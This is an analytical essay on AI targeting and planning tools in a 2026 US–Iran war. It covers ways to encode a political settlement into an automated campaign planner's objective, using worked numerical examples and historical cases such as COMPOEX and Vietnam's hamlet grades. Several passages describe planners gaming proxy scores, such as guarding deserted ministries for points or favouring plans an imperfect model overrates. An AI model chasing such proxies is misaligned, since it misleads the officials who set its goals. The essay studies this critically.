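Fighting over the strait resumed in late June, and American forces bombed targets around it for two weeks in July. O'Connor writes that by then the list of designated targets in Iran had been "mostly exhausted". The original report, Axios' *Top U.S. military commander in Middle East advised halting Hormuz bombing* (2026), makes a narrower claim. Its two unnamed sources said Cooper was talking about the area around the strait. Across the country, 20 per cent of the targets designated for Epic Fury had not been struck. Cooper advised that the strikes around the strait had reached the limit of their usefulness and should stop unless Trump wanted to return to major combat operations and strike the remaining 20 per cent. Trump paused the strikes. CENTCOM declined to comment, so this account of Cooper's private advice remains unconfirmed.

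The pause ended in September, when the two sides exchanged attacks again, and fighting has continued since at a lower level than in March. On 26 November Trump told troops that victory would come "whenever I want it to be", according to Israel National News' *Iran insists demands must be met before Strait of Hormuz reopens*. CBS News' *Iran claims more tankers hitting sea mines in Strait of Hormuz* reports that, as of 3 December, an American blockade had turned back 163 commercial vessels and Iran was claiming that another tanker had struck a mine. The Islamic Republic remains in power under Khamenei's son, and talks are deadlocked.

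### The aftermath on paper

In the first days of the war, the stated plan was for Iranians to handle the aftermath themselves. "The rest will be up to you, but we'll be there to help," Trump told them on 1 March, according to a transcript published by Senate Democrats. Washington had hoped for much the same from Iraqis in 1991. After six months of war, the Congressional Research Service could find no organised, broad-based opposition inside Iran that clearly threatened the regime.

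The June memorandum went further, committing the United States, as part of a final deal, to lifting sanctions and developing a $300 billion regional plan for Iran's reconstruction and economic development. It left the money, lenders and conditions to be settled in 60 days of talks, which expired on 17 August without a deal. The memorandum did not mention a new government because it was a bargain with the surviving one.

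In March, critics were already arguing that the shifting goals showed a lack of planning for the war and its aftermath, according to *Trump's Iran war timeline reveals uncertain US strategy and direction* (2026), a Reuters report in The News. An unnamed senior administration official told Zeteo that "We went in with no real mission and we all knew that", as quoted in *Why Trump's Iran War Was 'Doomed From the Very Start'*. The article is openly hostile to Trump, and the official may have wanted to avoid blame. War plans are also normally secret, so confused speeches cannot establish that the staff had no plan for the aftermath.

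### Did the tools matter?

Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, makes the best-known case that they did. He told O'Connor that militaries mainly use targeting systems to generate as many valuable targets as possible. The systems don't assess whether more strikes bring victory. He thinks leaders "have conflated speed/scale with military victory" and that a focus on the number of targets struck crowded out strategy. This resembles the invented planner that earned points for every target destroyed, except that in Iran humans judged the campaign.

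The April press conference and the change in aims both fit Feldstein's argument. In February the aims included a new government. By 1 April, in Air University's account of Trump's address, they covered Iran's missiles, navy, other security infrastructure and nuclear programme, most of which can be counted. But a government that wants to declare victory will also choose aims it thinks it has met, whether or not it still has the others in mind. Regime change soon came back, and in September Trump was asking on social media when the Iranian people would "rise up and fight". That looks to me like a president adjusting his claims to the moment, which could happen without a staff fixated on its own totals.

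Cooper worked with these systems every day, but their totals did not stop him from telling Washington in July that more bombing around the strait was pointless. The alternative he reportedly offered, however, was to strike the remaining targets on the list. Choosing a political alternative was not his responsibility, and the same division of work left the ending of earlier wars to others.

A second explanation is that political leaders never decided how the wars should end, and would not have done so with slower tools either. On the first day, before there was any strike total to impress him, Trump's aims already ranged from sinking Iran's navy to replacing its government. Israel's cabinet also openly disagreed about how the Gaza war should end. O'Connor recalls that General Curtis LeMay in Korea and Donald Rumsfeld in Afghanistan made similar remarks about running short of targets, decades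 before Maven in LeMay's case. Arquilla (2026), in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, blames strategic air power, which he thinks has failed again, this time with AI's help.

"Never" is a little too strong, because the June memorandum was an ending of sorts and the nuclear aim held throughout. It is also harder to show that the tools made no difference than that leaders were inconsistent. Trump forecast a war of four to five weeks. The bombing lasted 38 days, close to his forecast, but the war went on much longer. If confidence in fast targeting helped persuade him that the war would be short, then Maven mattered before the first strike, even though it only produced targets. Public evidence does not settle whether this happened.

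The third explanation, that faster planning left less time to think, is most convincing for individual strikes. On the first day, an American strike hit a girls' school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. According to Klare, a preliminary CENTCOM assessment found that intelligence maps still showed the site as part of a military base, and that the school went onto an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. Officials told the *New York Times* that the cause was probably human error and not the new technology. The Pentagon has not released its findings. Noah Sylvia, an analyst quoted in RUSI's *AI at war in Iran* (2026), said the tempo increased the pressure on commanders to create targets quickly.

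The timeline of the war as a whole counts against this explanation. Leaders had time to decide what they wanted, since the build-up took two months, and ten weeks passed between the April ceasefire and the memorandum. Speed may instead have weakened the American negotiating position by using up munitions before diplomacy had produced anything. An April estimate put American use at about a third of the pre-war stock of Tomahawk missiles, and the Pentagon later acknowledged "strategic inventory shortfalls".

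All three explanations place the cause in Washington, but Iran also had to agree to any settlement. American or Israeli attacks had cut short negotiations in the spring of 2025 and again in early 2026, so Tehran had reason to doubt that a signed deal would protect it. The memorandum then failed partly because Iran read one article as giving it control of traffic through the strait, which Washington would not accept. Neither side believed the other's promises, and better target lists could not have solved that problem.

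The plan that Trump approved before 28 February would be the most useful evidence. If it contained termination criteria and strike totals gradually replaced them in the daily briefings, Feldstein is largely right. If it contained none, the criteria were missing before the strike counts began, and the tools could at most have hidden their absence. Staff records of what planners did with the hours that Maven saved them could test the third explanation.

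## Writing the political settlement into the objective

Somebody has to write down the termination criteria before strike totals can displace them in a headquarters' briefings, and software also needs them in a form it can compute with. Designers have at least five ways to put them in that form, and the invented campaign shows how each affects the planner's choice. Plan A, the 20-day rush to the capital, scores −30 and has a 0.3 chance of a lasting settlement. Plan B, the 35-day advance that guards ministries and depots, scores −50 and has a 0.6 chance.

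### Scoring what the war leaves behind

The most direct method is a terminal value, here a score for the state of the country when combat ends. As before, the planner adds W points multiplied by the probability of a lasting settlement. The designers need a way to estimate that probability from conditions at the end of combat, such as how many police are still working and whether anyone can sign an agreement on the enemy's behalf.

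With W at 100, Plan A scores −30 + 30 = 0 and Plan B scores −50 + 60 = 10, so the planner picks B. Suppose the designers apply a discount factor of 0.99 a month to the settlement, which will take 60 months to prove durable. The 100 points are then worth about 55, A scores −13.6 and B scores −17.2, and the planner switches back to A. Officials who agreed on 100 points would need to know whether the software discounts them.

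Crediting the settlement on the last day of combat avoids most of this discounting. At the same daily factor of 0.99 that nearly erased the value of a settlement five years away, Plan A keeps 82 per cent of its terminal value, credited on day 20, and Plan B keeps 70 per cent, credited on day 35. If combat losses fall evenly over the campaign and the planner discounts them too, Plan B still scores just under three points higher.

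The method fails when the estimate is poor. At W = 100, Plan B needs a chance of settlement at least 0.2 higher than Plan A's. The planner will go back to Plan A if the estimator gives B 0.45 instead of 0.6. Designers who distrust such estimates may prefer to award points for things staff can observe, such as ten for each ministry under guard. The planner will then guard ministries whose clerks have all fled, because it earns the points whether or not anyone works there.

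### Requiring a minimum chance of peace

A government may not want to say how many soldiers' lives a settlement is worth. It can instead have the planner reject any plan whose chance of a lasting settlement is below, say, 0.5, and rank the rest by battlefield score. Plan A fails this constraint and Plan B meets it.

The constraint still implicitly assigns a value to the settlement. By rejecting A, the government gives up 20 points for an extra 0.3 chance of peace, which makes sense only if W is at least 67. The implied value also jumps at the threshold, since the rule would reject a plan with a 0.49 chance of peace even if it saved thousands of lives.

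Above the line, a higher chance of settlement does not improve a plan's score. Suppose Plan E takes 30 days, causes 140 deaths and has exactly a 0.5 chance of settlement. Its score of −44 beats B's by six points, even though its chance of settlement is 0.1 lower. A strong optimizer will keep finding plans like E that only just pass. Some will pass only because their chance of settlement was overestimated, so a government that wants a true chance of 0.5 should set the line above 0.5.

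Sometimes no plan passes. In the earlier version with a strong enemy, the overall chance of a settlement was 0.285 under A and 0.24 under B. If the war is optional, an empty list is probably the software's most useful output, because it means the available forces cannot bring about the peace the government wants. A country under invasion cannot use an empty list, so its planner needs a second rule, such as choosing the plan with the highest chance of a settlement, which here is A. Designers could also replace the constraint with a penalty for each point by which a plan falls short, but they would then have to choose the size of the penalty, which is equivalent to choosing W.

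A tired staff will be tempted to lower the threshold until a plan passes. At 0.25, Plan A passes and the software produces a normal-looking plan. Whoever set the threshold should at least know that the staff lowered it.

### Planning backwards from the peace

The third method is to start from the desired peace and work back, as Gideon Rose recommended to American leaders. In the invented campaign, the government might decide to keep the old police under new commanders while a provisional government takes over the ministries. The police need their stations, payroll records and some protection from the gangs that would otherwise rob the depots. That means reserving, say, four battalions to guard the records and depots from the day the army arrives. The combat planners get the remaining forces and a list of buildings they must not destroy.

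Plan A fails because it uses the four battalions in the assault. The software can detect this without W or a probability of settlement, and an officer can check it by looking at the plan. This is the method's main practical advantage, but the method depends on somebody having derived the right tasks.

*The Role of PMESII Modeling in a Continuous Cycle of Anticipation and Action* (Kott and Morse, 2016) describes how the international mission in Kosovo in 1999 planned on two timescales. The United Nations ran the civilian side with 5,000 international police and 3,000 administrators, advisers and trainers, alongside 44,000 NATO-led troops. A three-year plan described the political solution and several possible routes to it. Shorter plans, covering three to five months, each aimed at a "next state", such as holding a national election. In a planning method that later grew out of the mission's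 experience, managers begin each short plan by comparing the situation with the final aim, then give several planning teams different assumptions and choose among the strategies the teams produce.

Kott and Morse compare this with model predictive control, which engineers use when their model of a machine is imperfect. The controller plans over a long period, carries out only the first part, measures what happened and plans again. In their illustration, a mission is planned 18 months ahead and the plan is revised every three months. Frequent revision can limit the harm a wrong model does, but a settlement that counts at month 60 would not enter an 18-month window until month 42, more than three years after looters would have emptied the ministries. An automated planner of this kind would still need to include a terminal value, or the tasks derived from the peace, in every window.

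Planners can also derive the wrong objectives from the peace they want. In May 2003 the American occupation authority in Iraq barred senior members of the ruling Baath party from public jobs and dissolved the army. Both orders followed from the desired peace, an Iraq free of Saddam's apparatus, but they deprived the new state of many of the people who knew how to run it. Using templates from other countries carries the same risk. *Implementing Irregular Warfare Policy Using Modeling and Simulation* (2009) applied a model based on American experience in Bosnia and Kosovo to Afghanistan, a far larger country.

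Kosovo also shows how long a political settlement can remain unresolved. The Security Council left the territory's final status undecided, Serbia still rejects the independence that Kosovo declared in 2008, and NATO troops were still there a quarter of a century after they arrived.

### Deciding when to stop

A planner with a purely battlefield score cannot sensibly evaluate an early end to the war. Every item in the invented score is a penalty, so if the planner could stop at any time, its best plan would be to stop on the first day with a score of zero. The order to bring down the enemy government prevents this, but it also forces the planner to keep fighting until the government falls, whatever the enemy offers.

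Making termination criteria part of the plan fixes this, provided the score includes the settlement. Each day or week, the planner compares the value of ending the war on the available terms with that of the best way of continuing. This can change which plan it prefers at the outset. Suppose W = 50, so that Plan A scores −15 and Plan B −20 if the war runs its full course, and the enemy may offer terms on day 10. By then, A has lost 50 soldiers and B 40. Under A, looting has already begun in the towns behind the army, so the terms have a 0.4 chance of lasting, against 0.7 under B.

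| | Accept terms on day 10 | Fight to the end |
|---|---|---|
| Plan A | −15 + 20 = 5 | −15 |
| Plan B | −14 + 35 = 21 | −20 |

B is the better choice if the chance of an offer is above about 24 per cent, but a planner that never considers stopping would still choose A.

The estimated chance that the terms will last must account for whether the enemy will keep them, which raises the commitment problem from bargaining theory again. An enemy that knows the planner's stopping rule can also exploit it by offering just enough to trigger a halt and then rearming. A planner that recalculates every day and stops as soon as ending the war looks better than continuing will tend to stop on a day when its estimate of the settlement is too optimistic. Requiring ending to look better for several days in a row would help, though it would prolong the war by a few days.

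Badly chosen termination criteria can end a war too early or with too little settled. In 1991 the coalition's criteria were mostly about Kuwait, so they were met before anyone had considered that the Iraqi regime might use its helicopters to suppress uprisings at home.

### Keeping later tasks possible

The last method penalizes a plan for making later tasks impossible, so no one has to say exactly what the settlement should be. Suppose a staff lists ten things a future government might need to do, such as paying the police, holding an election or collecting customs, and judges that three remain possible after Plan A and seven after Plan B. If a plan loses c points for each task it rules out, A scores −30 − 7c and B scores −50 − 3c, so B scores higher when c is above 5.

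The idea comes from research on side effects, the damage an AI system does while pursuing its goal because its instructions don't protect the thing damaged. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), Victoria Krakovna and colleagues gave the agent an extra reward for remaining able to perform possible future tasks. Their agent can still take irreversible steps when its current task requires them. That suits a campaign, because both plans permanently depose the enemy government, so the penalty for doing so is the same for each and doesn't affect the choice between them.

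A simple version of this reward gives the planner credit for keeping every task possible. If the citizens of the captured capital storm the secret police headquarters and disband the force, some later tasks become impossible, so the planner has a reason to defend the secret police. Krakovna and colleagues call this an interference incentive and propose counting only the tasks that would have remained possible if the agent had done nothing. They showed that this works when each action has one certain result, but left cases involving chance for later work. In a war, someone would also have to estimate what would have happened to the country without the invasion, which is another political forecast.

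The list of tasks matters as much. If the staff leaves out the four on which the plans differ, the plans receive the same penalty and A wins. Krakovna and colleagues suggested that people's preferences could inform the choice of tasks. *Be Considerate*, a 2022 paper from a group at the University of Toronto, makes the agent's reward depend partly on whether other agents can still do what they want to do. This is closer to what an invader should measure, because the people who have to run the country afterwards are not in its army.

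*Anticipatory Planning* (2023) estimates how much effort later tasks will take instead of whether they remain possible, so its estimate is a terminal value. In one of its examples, a robot has to put a coloured block in a red region. A short-sighted planner clears another block out of the way into the blue region, which the next task needs, and then has to move it again. The anticipatory planner puts that block in the white region instead, which takes slightly more effort at the start. The tests ran 100 different sequences of ten tasks in each of 32 block worlds. The robot could learn how much effort later tasks usually take because they came from a known set, but an army doesn't occupy the same country often enough to learn this way.

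### Simulating a whole society

All of these methods rely on a forecast of what happens after the fighting, even those that don't state a probability. Backward planning, for example, assumes that guarding payroll records will lead to a working police force. The American military spent much of the 2000s trying to make such forecasts with computers.

The best-known attempt was COMPOEX (Conflict Modeling, Planning and Outcomes Experimentation), a programme of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and Joint Forces Command. A planner entered diplomatic, economic, informational and military actions on a timeline, and linked models estimated their effects on a country's politics, military, economy, society, information and infrastructure (PMESII). According to Kott and Morse, such a tool can track hundreds of variables over many years in weekly steps. Kott had co-written papers presenting COMPOEX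 and so had reason to favour such tools, but he and Morse urge great caution in using them.

COMPOEX was a serious attempt to model the civilian side of a country, which the invented planner's simulator left out. *Strategic Analysis of Irregular Warfare* (Lukens, 2010) lists eight linked models in the version that Pentagon analysts used for an African counterinsurgency, covering the rule of law, the economy, population, the media, the power structure, corruption, irregular warfare and counterterrorism. The economic model came from macroeconomics, and the counterterrorism model was a network of linked probabilities. Four of the eight used system dynamics, which represents a society as quantities that feed back on each other. The *National Security Project*, an account by the contractor NSI, also describes a simulation of how groups of leaders make decisions and how outsiders can influence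 them.

*A Human-Centered C2 Assessment of Model and Simulation Enhanced Planning Tools* (Hansberger, Spain and Schreiber, 2014) reports on a two-week trial in which 25 people planned for Afghanistan. Ten people working part- and full-time had spent about 600 hours building the models beforehand. In the second week, the participants defined and explored 592 different actions. To measure understanding, the researchers asked them how closely concepts such as the Afghan government and regional power brokers were related, and compared their answers with those of a former special adviser to the US embassy in Kabul. The similarity between the participants' answers and the adviser's nearly doubled in nine days.

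This shows that the participants came to think more like one expert, who may have been wrong about Afghanistan. Hansberger and colleagues acknowledge that the trial had no control group, so two weeks of discussion among the participants might have had the same effect. Participants rated the models much higher for exploring the situation than for predicting it, which they rated about neutral.

The African study, from 2007 to 2009, was the largest practical use. Teams played the intervening nations, their opponents and the local population in a war game called the X-Game, while another team ran the models and a panel of experts judged the results. The experts saw the models' estimates but could overrule them. Lukens says people played only the first two years, in four six-month turns, and the computers then analysed the full ten. The country's identity is classified, so outsiders cannot check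 the forecasts against what happened.

Accounts of the study's success conflict. Kott and Morse write that its organisers reported achieving their objectives of producing an initial plan for helping a friendly government. Lukens, an army colonel, calls the results "highly unreliable" and useless for deciding what forces to buy. Both could be true, since a game can produce a sensible plan without showing how many brigades the army needs. Lukens argues that the irregular warfare model alone had about 1,000 equations and that one wrong equation could invalidate it, which is a good reason to distrust the totals. His own alternative, with four groups of people and a handful of equations, is easier to inspect, but he illustrates it with two invented scenarios and does not fit it to any war.

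Other tests had similar limits. The thesis *Ascertaining Validity in the Abstract Realm of PMESII Simulation Models* (2009) ran an Iraq scenario more than 75,000 times in another simulation, the Peace Support Operations Model, and identified the factors that mattered most within the model. Repeated runs are a good way to learn how a simulation behaves, but they add no information about Iraq beyond what the simulation's designers put in.

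By May 2009 COMPOEX had few users left. In the emails that make up Hansberger's *COMPOEX* (2009), an officer at Joint Forces Command wrote that his headquarters had it "on the shelf" and that Pacific Command no longer used it. The Pentagon's analysts still used it, with contractors operating it, and an army centre in New Jersey was using its framework to test other social models. DARPA later started another programme with a similar aim. According to DARPA's *Causal Exploration* page, existing tools need expert modellers to run them and databases that nobody can update automatically.

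The broadest review is Connable's *Modeling, simulation, and operations analysis in Afghanistan and Iraq* (2014), a RAND Corporation study for the Pentagon. It found that analysts often helped with tactics, supply and protecting troops, and were least effective at assessing campaigns and deciding what forces to build. In the accompanying summary, RAND (2014) warned that spending more on campaign models without reconsidering the theory behind them would be "putting good money after bad".

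People can still learn from a model that predicts badly. *Six (or So) Things You Can Do with a Bad Model* (Hodges, 1991) argues this for policy models that nobody can properly check, including the central combat models. Kott and Morse give examples for social models. A planner who disagrees with an estimate has to explain why, and often discovers an assumption she had never stated or an effect she had overlooked.

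An optimizer cannot use a bad model in this way. It treats the estimated chance of peace as fact, so its search favours plans the model overrates. Connecting something like COMPOEX to a modern automated planner would therefore be riskier than giving it to a human staff, and a faster search would increase the risk. It would be safer to let the model suggest missing tasks but leave its numbers out of the score.

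### Grading hamlets in Vietnam

A planner could measure a society as the war goes on instead of simulating it. The American military in Vietnam had been under pressure to show progress in its numbers since the early 1960s. According to *The War in Numbers*, the most conspicuous sources of that pressure at the time were the defense secretary, Robert McNamara, and the American commander, General Paul Harkins. Important measures then included the ratio of each side's losses and of the weapons each captured. The Hamlet Evaluation System, which began in January 1967, was an improvement because it tried to measure government control of the countryside.

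Each month, the American adviser in every district graded each hamlet by answering 18 questions on military, political, economic and social criteria, half about security and half about development. The grades ran from A to E, with a V for hamlets under Viet Cong control, and staff in Saigon turned them into national percentages. A hamlet graded C or better counted as relatively secure.

Pool, Fowler and colleagues soon tested the system for the army. For *Hamlet Evaluation System Study* (1968), they visited 40 district teams and compared the advisers' grades with ratings by the study's analysts and by residents and hamlet chiefs interviewed by Vietnamese staff. The security grades were reasonably reliable, but it was less clear that observers agreed about development, the half closer to a political settlement. Grades were more reliable where the adviser knew Vietnamese or had a civilian colleague.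 The team found no evidence that advisers were inflating their grades.

Accounts of officers faking progress often omit that last finding, which counts against the simplest version of the story. But Pool and colleagues noted that they had tested only whether observers agreed with each other. They had no independent standard for checking whether the grades were true. They evidently saw the danger of pressure distorting the grades, since they also recommended judging advisers on candour and accuracy and keeping provincial headquarters from pressing them over changes in grades.

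The distortion is easier to find higher up. In January 1968 Robert Komer, who ran the pacification programme, announced that two-thirds of the population lived in relatively secure areas. Days later the Tet offensive hit most of the country's main towns, and the figure fell to about 60 per cent within weeks. The grades may have described hamlets fairly on the days advisers visited, but they did not measure what an enemy with regular troops hidden nearby could do next.

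The grades then became a target in the Accelerated Pacification Campaign, which began in November 1968 and aimed to raise about 1,000 contested hamlets to "relatively secure" by the end of January. A target like that rewards sending small units to many hamlets just below the required grade and offers no reward for helping a town far below it. Officials reported that most of the chosen hamlets had reached the grade by the deadline. A planning tool scored on the same percentage would have chosen the same hamlets faster.

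A 1970 revision was meant to reduce bias by having advisers answer factual questions while a computer in Saigon worked out the grades. By the early 1970s the reported share of people in relatively secure hamlets was above 90 per cent. North Vietnam conquered the South in 1975 with a conventional army. The hamlets may well have been as safe as the grades suggested, but the grades did not measure whether South Vietnam could defend itself after the Americans left.

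The data had some value. *The Dynamics of Violence in Vietnam*, by the political scientists Stathis Kalyvas and Matthew Kocher, found that killings of civilians varied with the level of territorial control recorded in the data, as existing theories predicted. Bithorn (2014), in *The Haunting Rhymes of America's Wars in Vietnam and Afghanistan*, wanted a similar system for Afghanistan, where he thought commanders' measures concentrated too much on the enemy. He has a point, because a flawed measure of the population's situation is better than none, but treating the measure as the aim caused the trouble.

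### How good does the forecast have to be?

In the best-known study of political forecasts, the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected predictions from 284 experts over about two decades. He reported in 2005 that they did only a little better than chance and failed to beat simple rules, such as assuming that recent trends would continue. He later wrote that their accuracy fell towards chance about five years out, which matches the 60 months of the invented settlement.

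Statistical forecasting of violence has improved since then, but it does not predict who will govern or whether the other side will keep its word. VIEWS, a forecasting system run by researchers in Uppsala and Oslo, publishes monthly predictions of deaths in armed conflict up to three years ahead. In its 2023/24 competition, teams had to forecast deaths for the year to June 2025 as a range of possible tolls with probabilities instead of a single number. An AI campaign planner could use forecasts in that form for the insurgent attacks that might follow each plan.

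Language models might do better than Tetlock's experts, but nobody can score a 2026 model's five-year forecasts until 2031. Asking the model about older wars mostly tests its memory, because its training text describes how they ended.

Choosing between two plans, however, requires much less than an accurate forecast, because Plan B beats Plan A whenever its chance of settlement is higher by more than 20/W.

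| Points for a lasting settlement (W) | Advantage Plan B needs |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.20 |
| 200 | 0.10 |
| 400 | 0.05 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 |

A government that cares a great deal about the settlement can therefore tolerate wide uncertainty about its chances, as long as it is confident that guarding the ministries improves them. An expert might not know whether the chance under B is 0.4 or 0.7 but still be sure that it is higher than under A. If she is wrong about that, though, a large W makes the mistake worse. It is hard to establish how often experts are right about which plan gives the better chance, because an army carries out only one plan and nobody sees what the other would have produced.

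## Who sets, checks and revises the political aim

In the invented campaign, software can calculate that Plan B is the better choice if a lasting settlement is worth more than 67 points. Software cannot determine what the settlement is worth, so an official has to decide, and may decide differently after a month of fighting.

### Cheap forecasts and scarce judgment

In *Prediction and Judgment* (*International Security*, 2022), the economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay argue that AI makes human judgment more important in war. They divide a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action. Prediction means filling in missing information, and judgment means deciding what the possible results are worth. In *Artificial Intelligence And the Human Context of War*, published in The National Interest, they use the example of an umbrella. A machine can forecast rain, but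 a person has to decide whether staying dry is worth the bother of carrying one. Because prediction and judgment are used together, easier forecasting should increase the demand for people who can decide what the forecasts are for.

Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020) argue in *Artificial Intelligence in War* that the supreme act of judgment in command is defining the utility function, meaning the objectives and the limits on how to pursue them. In the invented campaign, that means choosing W and the list of buildings the army must not destroy. They expect machines to do best where data are plentiful and goals are clear, as in logistics. Clear goals with poor data are dangerous, because the machine acts on bad estimates as if they were reliable. They place planning among the tasks with plentiful data and difficult judgment, where people and machines should work together. That description fits planning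 for roads and fuel, but data about whether a defeated population will accept a new government are sparse, so a planner with a fixed score for the settlement falls into the dangerous category.

They also point out that if leaders can specify their judgment in advance, one decision at the top can govern many cases. W works this way, since one number chosen in the capital would shape every plan that lower headquarters produce. A bad choice of W would therefore affect as many plans as a good one.

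Goldfarb and Lindsay's 2020 claim that AI is of little help with political preferences and moral values is now dated. A current language model can draft and rank plausible aims for a war to free an occupied neighbour in seconds. GPT-4o recommended national policy to students in the War College exercise of July 2025. An essay published by CSIS, a Washington think tank, predicts that the line between machine prediction and human judgment will blur.

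A drafted aim can still be a prediction of what a competent official would write. Software could also estimate W from past decisions. If a government once gave up 30 points on the battlefield for an extra 0.2 chance of peace, it implicitly valued the settlement at 150 points or more. But the estimate assumes that the government would make the same choice in a different war, and that it knows what it wants. A program trained on President Trump's statements about Iran in March 2026 would have had to choose between unconditional surrender and a regime change that had supposedly already happened, and more data would not have helped if nobody had decided between them.

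Authority also matters. A president answers to voters and Congress for the aims of a war, and a model does not, even if its draft is better than the president's. Goldfarb and Lindsay's conclusion therefore needs a small amendment. AI is making it easier to draft aims as well as to forecast, but the few people entitled to choose the aims still have limited attention. Demand for their judgment can rise while they supply the same amount of it, or less.

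The aim will also need revising because the enemy reacts. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect an adversary facing good AI to change the problem, so that wars drag on without a clear result. Iran's closure of the Strait of Hormuz in response to the bombing fits this, although weaker states used similar tactics long before AI.

### Three views of the soldier's share

The American political scientist Samuel Huntington gave the classic account of the division of labour between statesmen and officers in *The Soldier and the State* (1957). He saw officers as professionals, like doctors, whose expertise is the management of violence. He argued that civilians control them best by leaving them alone within that field and keeping them out of politics. The statesman sets the goal, and the officer advises him on what the armed forces can do, then carries out the decision even if he thinks it unwise. Huntington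 thought this protected both sides, because officers who take up political causes endanger the state and politicians who interfere with tactics weaken the army.

An AI planner built on this view would receive a finished objective from political leaders, including W, the limits and the termination criteria, and would plan only the military part. This is defensible if the objective is complete, but a missing W becomes zero. Huntington's officer has a duty to advise, so the planner should report that the faster plan uses the battalions that could have guarded the ministries. It could also refuse to run while the settlement field is blank, which is easier for software than for a colonel whose general wants a plan quickly.

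Eliot Cohen, an American scholar of strategy, attacked this division in *Supreme Command* (2002), a study of Lincoln, Clemenceau, Churchill and Ben-Gurion. He thought they succeeded by constantly questioning their generals. He called the relationship an "unequal dialogue", in which both sides speak bluntly but the civilian always has the last word. No military matter is off limits, because details can have political effects and generals often disagree. In one of his examples, a British exercise of 1941 assumed that the Germans could put five divisions ashore in Norfolk and have them in action within 48 hours, and Churchill asked how many ships that would take.

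On Cohen's view, a minister should be able to see the planner's assumptions and its second-choice plan, and ask what happens if she values the settlement differently. In the invented campaign, she would learn that the software picks Plan A at W = 50 and Plan B at W = 100. Fast planning helps because she can get an alternative the same morning instead of waiting a month.

Cohen chose four exceptional leaders, and an ordinary minister with the same powers might do worse. She would also meet less resistance from software than Churchill did from his generals, who could lose their tempers with him. If she dislikes a machine's plan, she can keep changing W until she gets one she likes. The planner should therefore record every value she tries.

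William Davis, a former naval officer who teaches at the US Army's staff college, thinks the fixed end state is the problem. Davis (2016), in *The End of End State*, argues that political leaders need ambiguity and flexibility, while military planners try to "plan away" uncertainty. He traces most of the American military's strategic vocabulary to tactics, where a unit can reasonably know when its task is finished. He wants the Pentagon to change its planning language because he thinks trying to change political or military culture usually backfires. He criticized the statement in joint doctrine that "planning begins with the end state in mind", which remained in the next year's edition, reprinted by The Lightning Press as *JP 5-0, Joint Planning (2017)*. A 2019 Joint Staff note conceded, though, that end states are unhelpful in long competitions between states.

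A numerical example illustrates Davis's advice. Suppose a state has not decided whether it wants a new government in the enemy capital or a deal with the old one, and three plans have the same battlefield score. Plan F removes the whole leadership, which gives a 0.6 chance of a lasting settlement under a new government and no chance of a deal. Plan G spares the leadership, which gives a 0.6 chance of a deal and no chance of a new government. Plan H spares only a few officials who could sign an agreement, which gives a 0.4 chance of whichever ending the state chooses.

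A planner that must commit to one ending on the first day will choose F or G over H. But if the two aims are equally likely to prevail, F and G each have a 0.3 chance of delivering what the government turns out to want, and H has a 0.4 chance. H is the best plan as long as the probability of wanting a new government is between one-third and two-thirds.

The case against Davis is that vague aims can do harm too. In the Hoover Institution's *Think Before You Act* (2016), Jim Mattis, the retired Marine general who became defense secretary a few months later, and the policy scholar Kori Schake say every campaign should start with a very clear idea of how it should end. PolicyEd, Hoover's teaching site, adds that confusion about the end state destroys trust that took years to build. Allies and local officials will hesitate to commit themselves if they don't know whom the victor means to leave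 in charge.

Plan H answers part of this objection because it has two possible endings, even though it doesn't choose between them. An optimizer needs at least a list of endings and rough weights for them, and without these it defaults to optimizing for the battle. Davis's view is a good guide to writing the aim before the war, and Cohen's is a good guide to handling it afterwards. Huntington's view is the least suited to software because it depends on politicians giving complete instructions and on officers noticing when they haven't.

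### The reviews that already exist

American joint doctrine leaves the decision to end a war to civilians. Under the 2020 edition of the joint planning manual, the president or the secretary of defense approves the termination criteria. The *JP 5-0 Executive Summary* also describes planning as a way to give both officials options and advice before commanders turn national guidance into specific operations. The doctrine therefore already provides for the aim that an AI planner needs, but officials usually state it in phrases such as "a stable and secure region". An AI planner cannot score plans against that phrase until somebody has decided what counts as stable.

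Civilians have several chances to examine a plan. Since 1986 the law has required the secretary of defense to give written policy guidance for contingency plans, and the under secretary for policy helps review the plans. During planning, the commander also brings the work to the secretary or his policy staff for what doctrine calls in-progress reviews, where they can question the assumptions, compare the options and approve or reject the finished plan. The Joint Staff, the services and other commands check whether the plan is adequate, feasible, acceptable, complete and consistent with doctrine. Annex V of the plan covers cooperation with civilian agencies.

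These reviews mostly take place inside one department. Plans are secret, and diplomats' influence depends heavily on how much the Pentagon shows them and how early. A reviewer can also judge a plan complete because it has an Annex V, even if no civilian agency has promised to provide any of the people the annex mentions.

Doctrine changes much more slowly than AI tools do. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *CJCSM 5120.01D* (2025), the manual on how to write joint doctrine, introduced a 300-day process for revising a publication and a 100-day process for changing one. The U.S. Army War College's *AY27 Campaign Planning Handbook* (2026) still treats joint and service doctrine as the authoritative sources for planning. A rule about AI planners could therefore take most of a year to enter doctrine, while the Department of War wants new commercial models in use within 30 days of release. Commanders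 can issue their own orders sooner and will probably have to.

### Who would do the checking

Reviewing plans for ending a war requires people who know how wars end. The US Army founded a peacekeeping institute in 1993. In 2005, after reports from Iraq and Afghanistan, it added stabilisation to the institute's work and renamed it the Peacekeeping and Stability Operations Institute (PKSOI). The institute came close to abolition in 2018, when *Save the U.S. Army's Peacekeeping and Stability Operations Institute*, an open letter in War on the Rocks, protested against what it called the Army's imminent decision to eliminate it.

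In April 2025 the Army announced that the Peacekeeping and Stability Operations Institute (PKSOI) had become the Security Force Assistance and Stability Integration Directorate, with a mission expanded to include advising foreign armies (Bortz, 2025, *New Name, Expanded Mission for Peacekeeping and Stability Operations Institute*). Its deputy director, T.J. Moffatt, said the reason to prepare for stability work, including consolidating gains during combat, was as compelling as the reason to prepare for combat. PKSOI's website, which keeps the old address, still describes it as the American armed forces' joint proponent for peacekeeping and stability, the office that leads on doctrine and training in those areas.

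The units it was meant to support have shrunk. The Army created six advisory brigades between 2017 and 2020 so that combat brigades would not have to keep doing the advising. *Army shifts advisory mission to Western Hemisphere Command* (Sampson, 2026) reported that the Army inactivated the command in charge of them in January 2026 and confirmed only that two brigades would stay. A spokesman said the change would return experienced advisers to "formations that generate combat power". The Army had also closed a $7 million-a-year office that helped plan operations in ways that would limit civilian deaths, according to an unnamed official quoted in *Army Eliminates Office for Minimizing Civilian Deaths on Battlefields* (2025).

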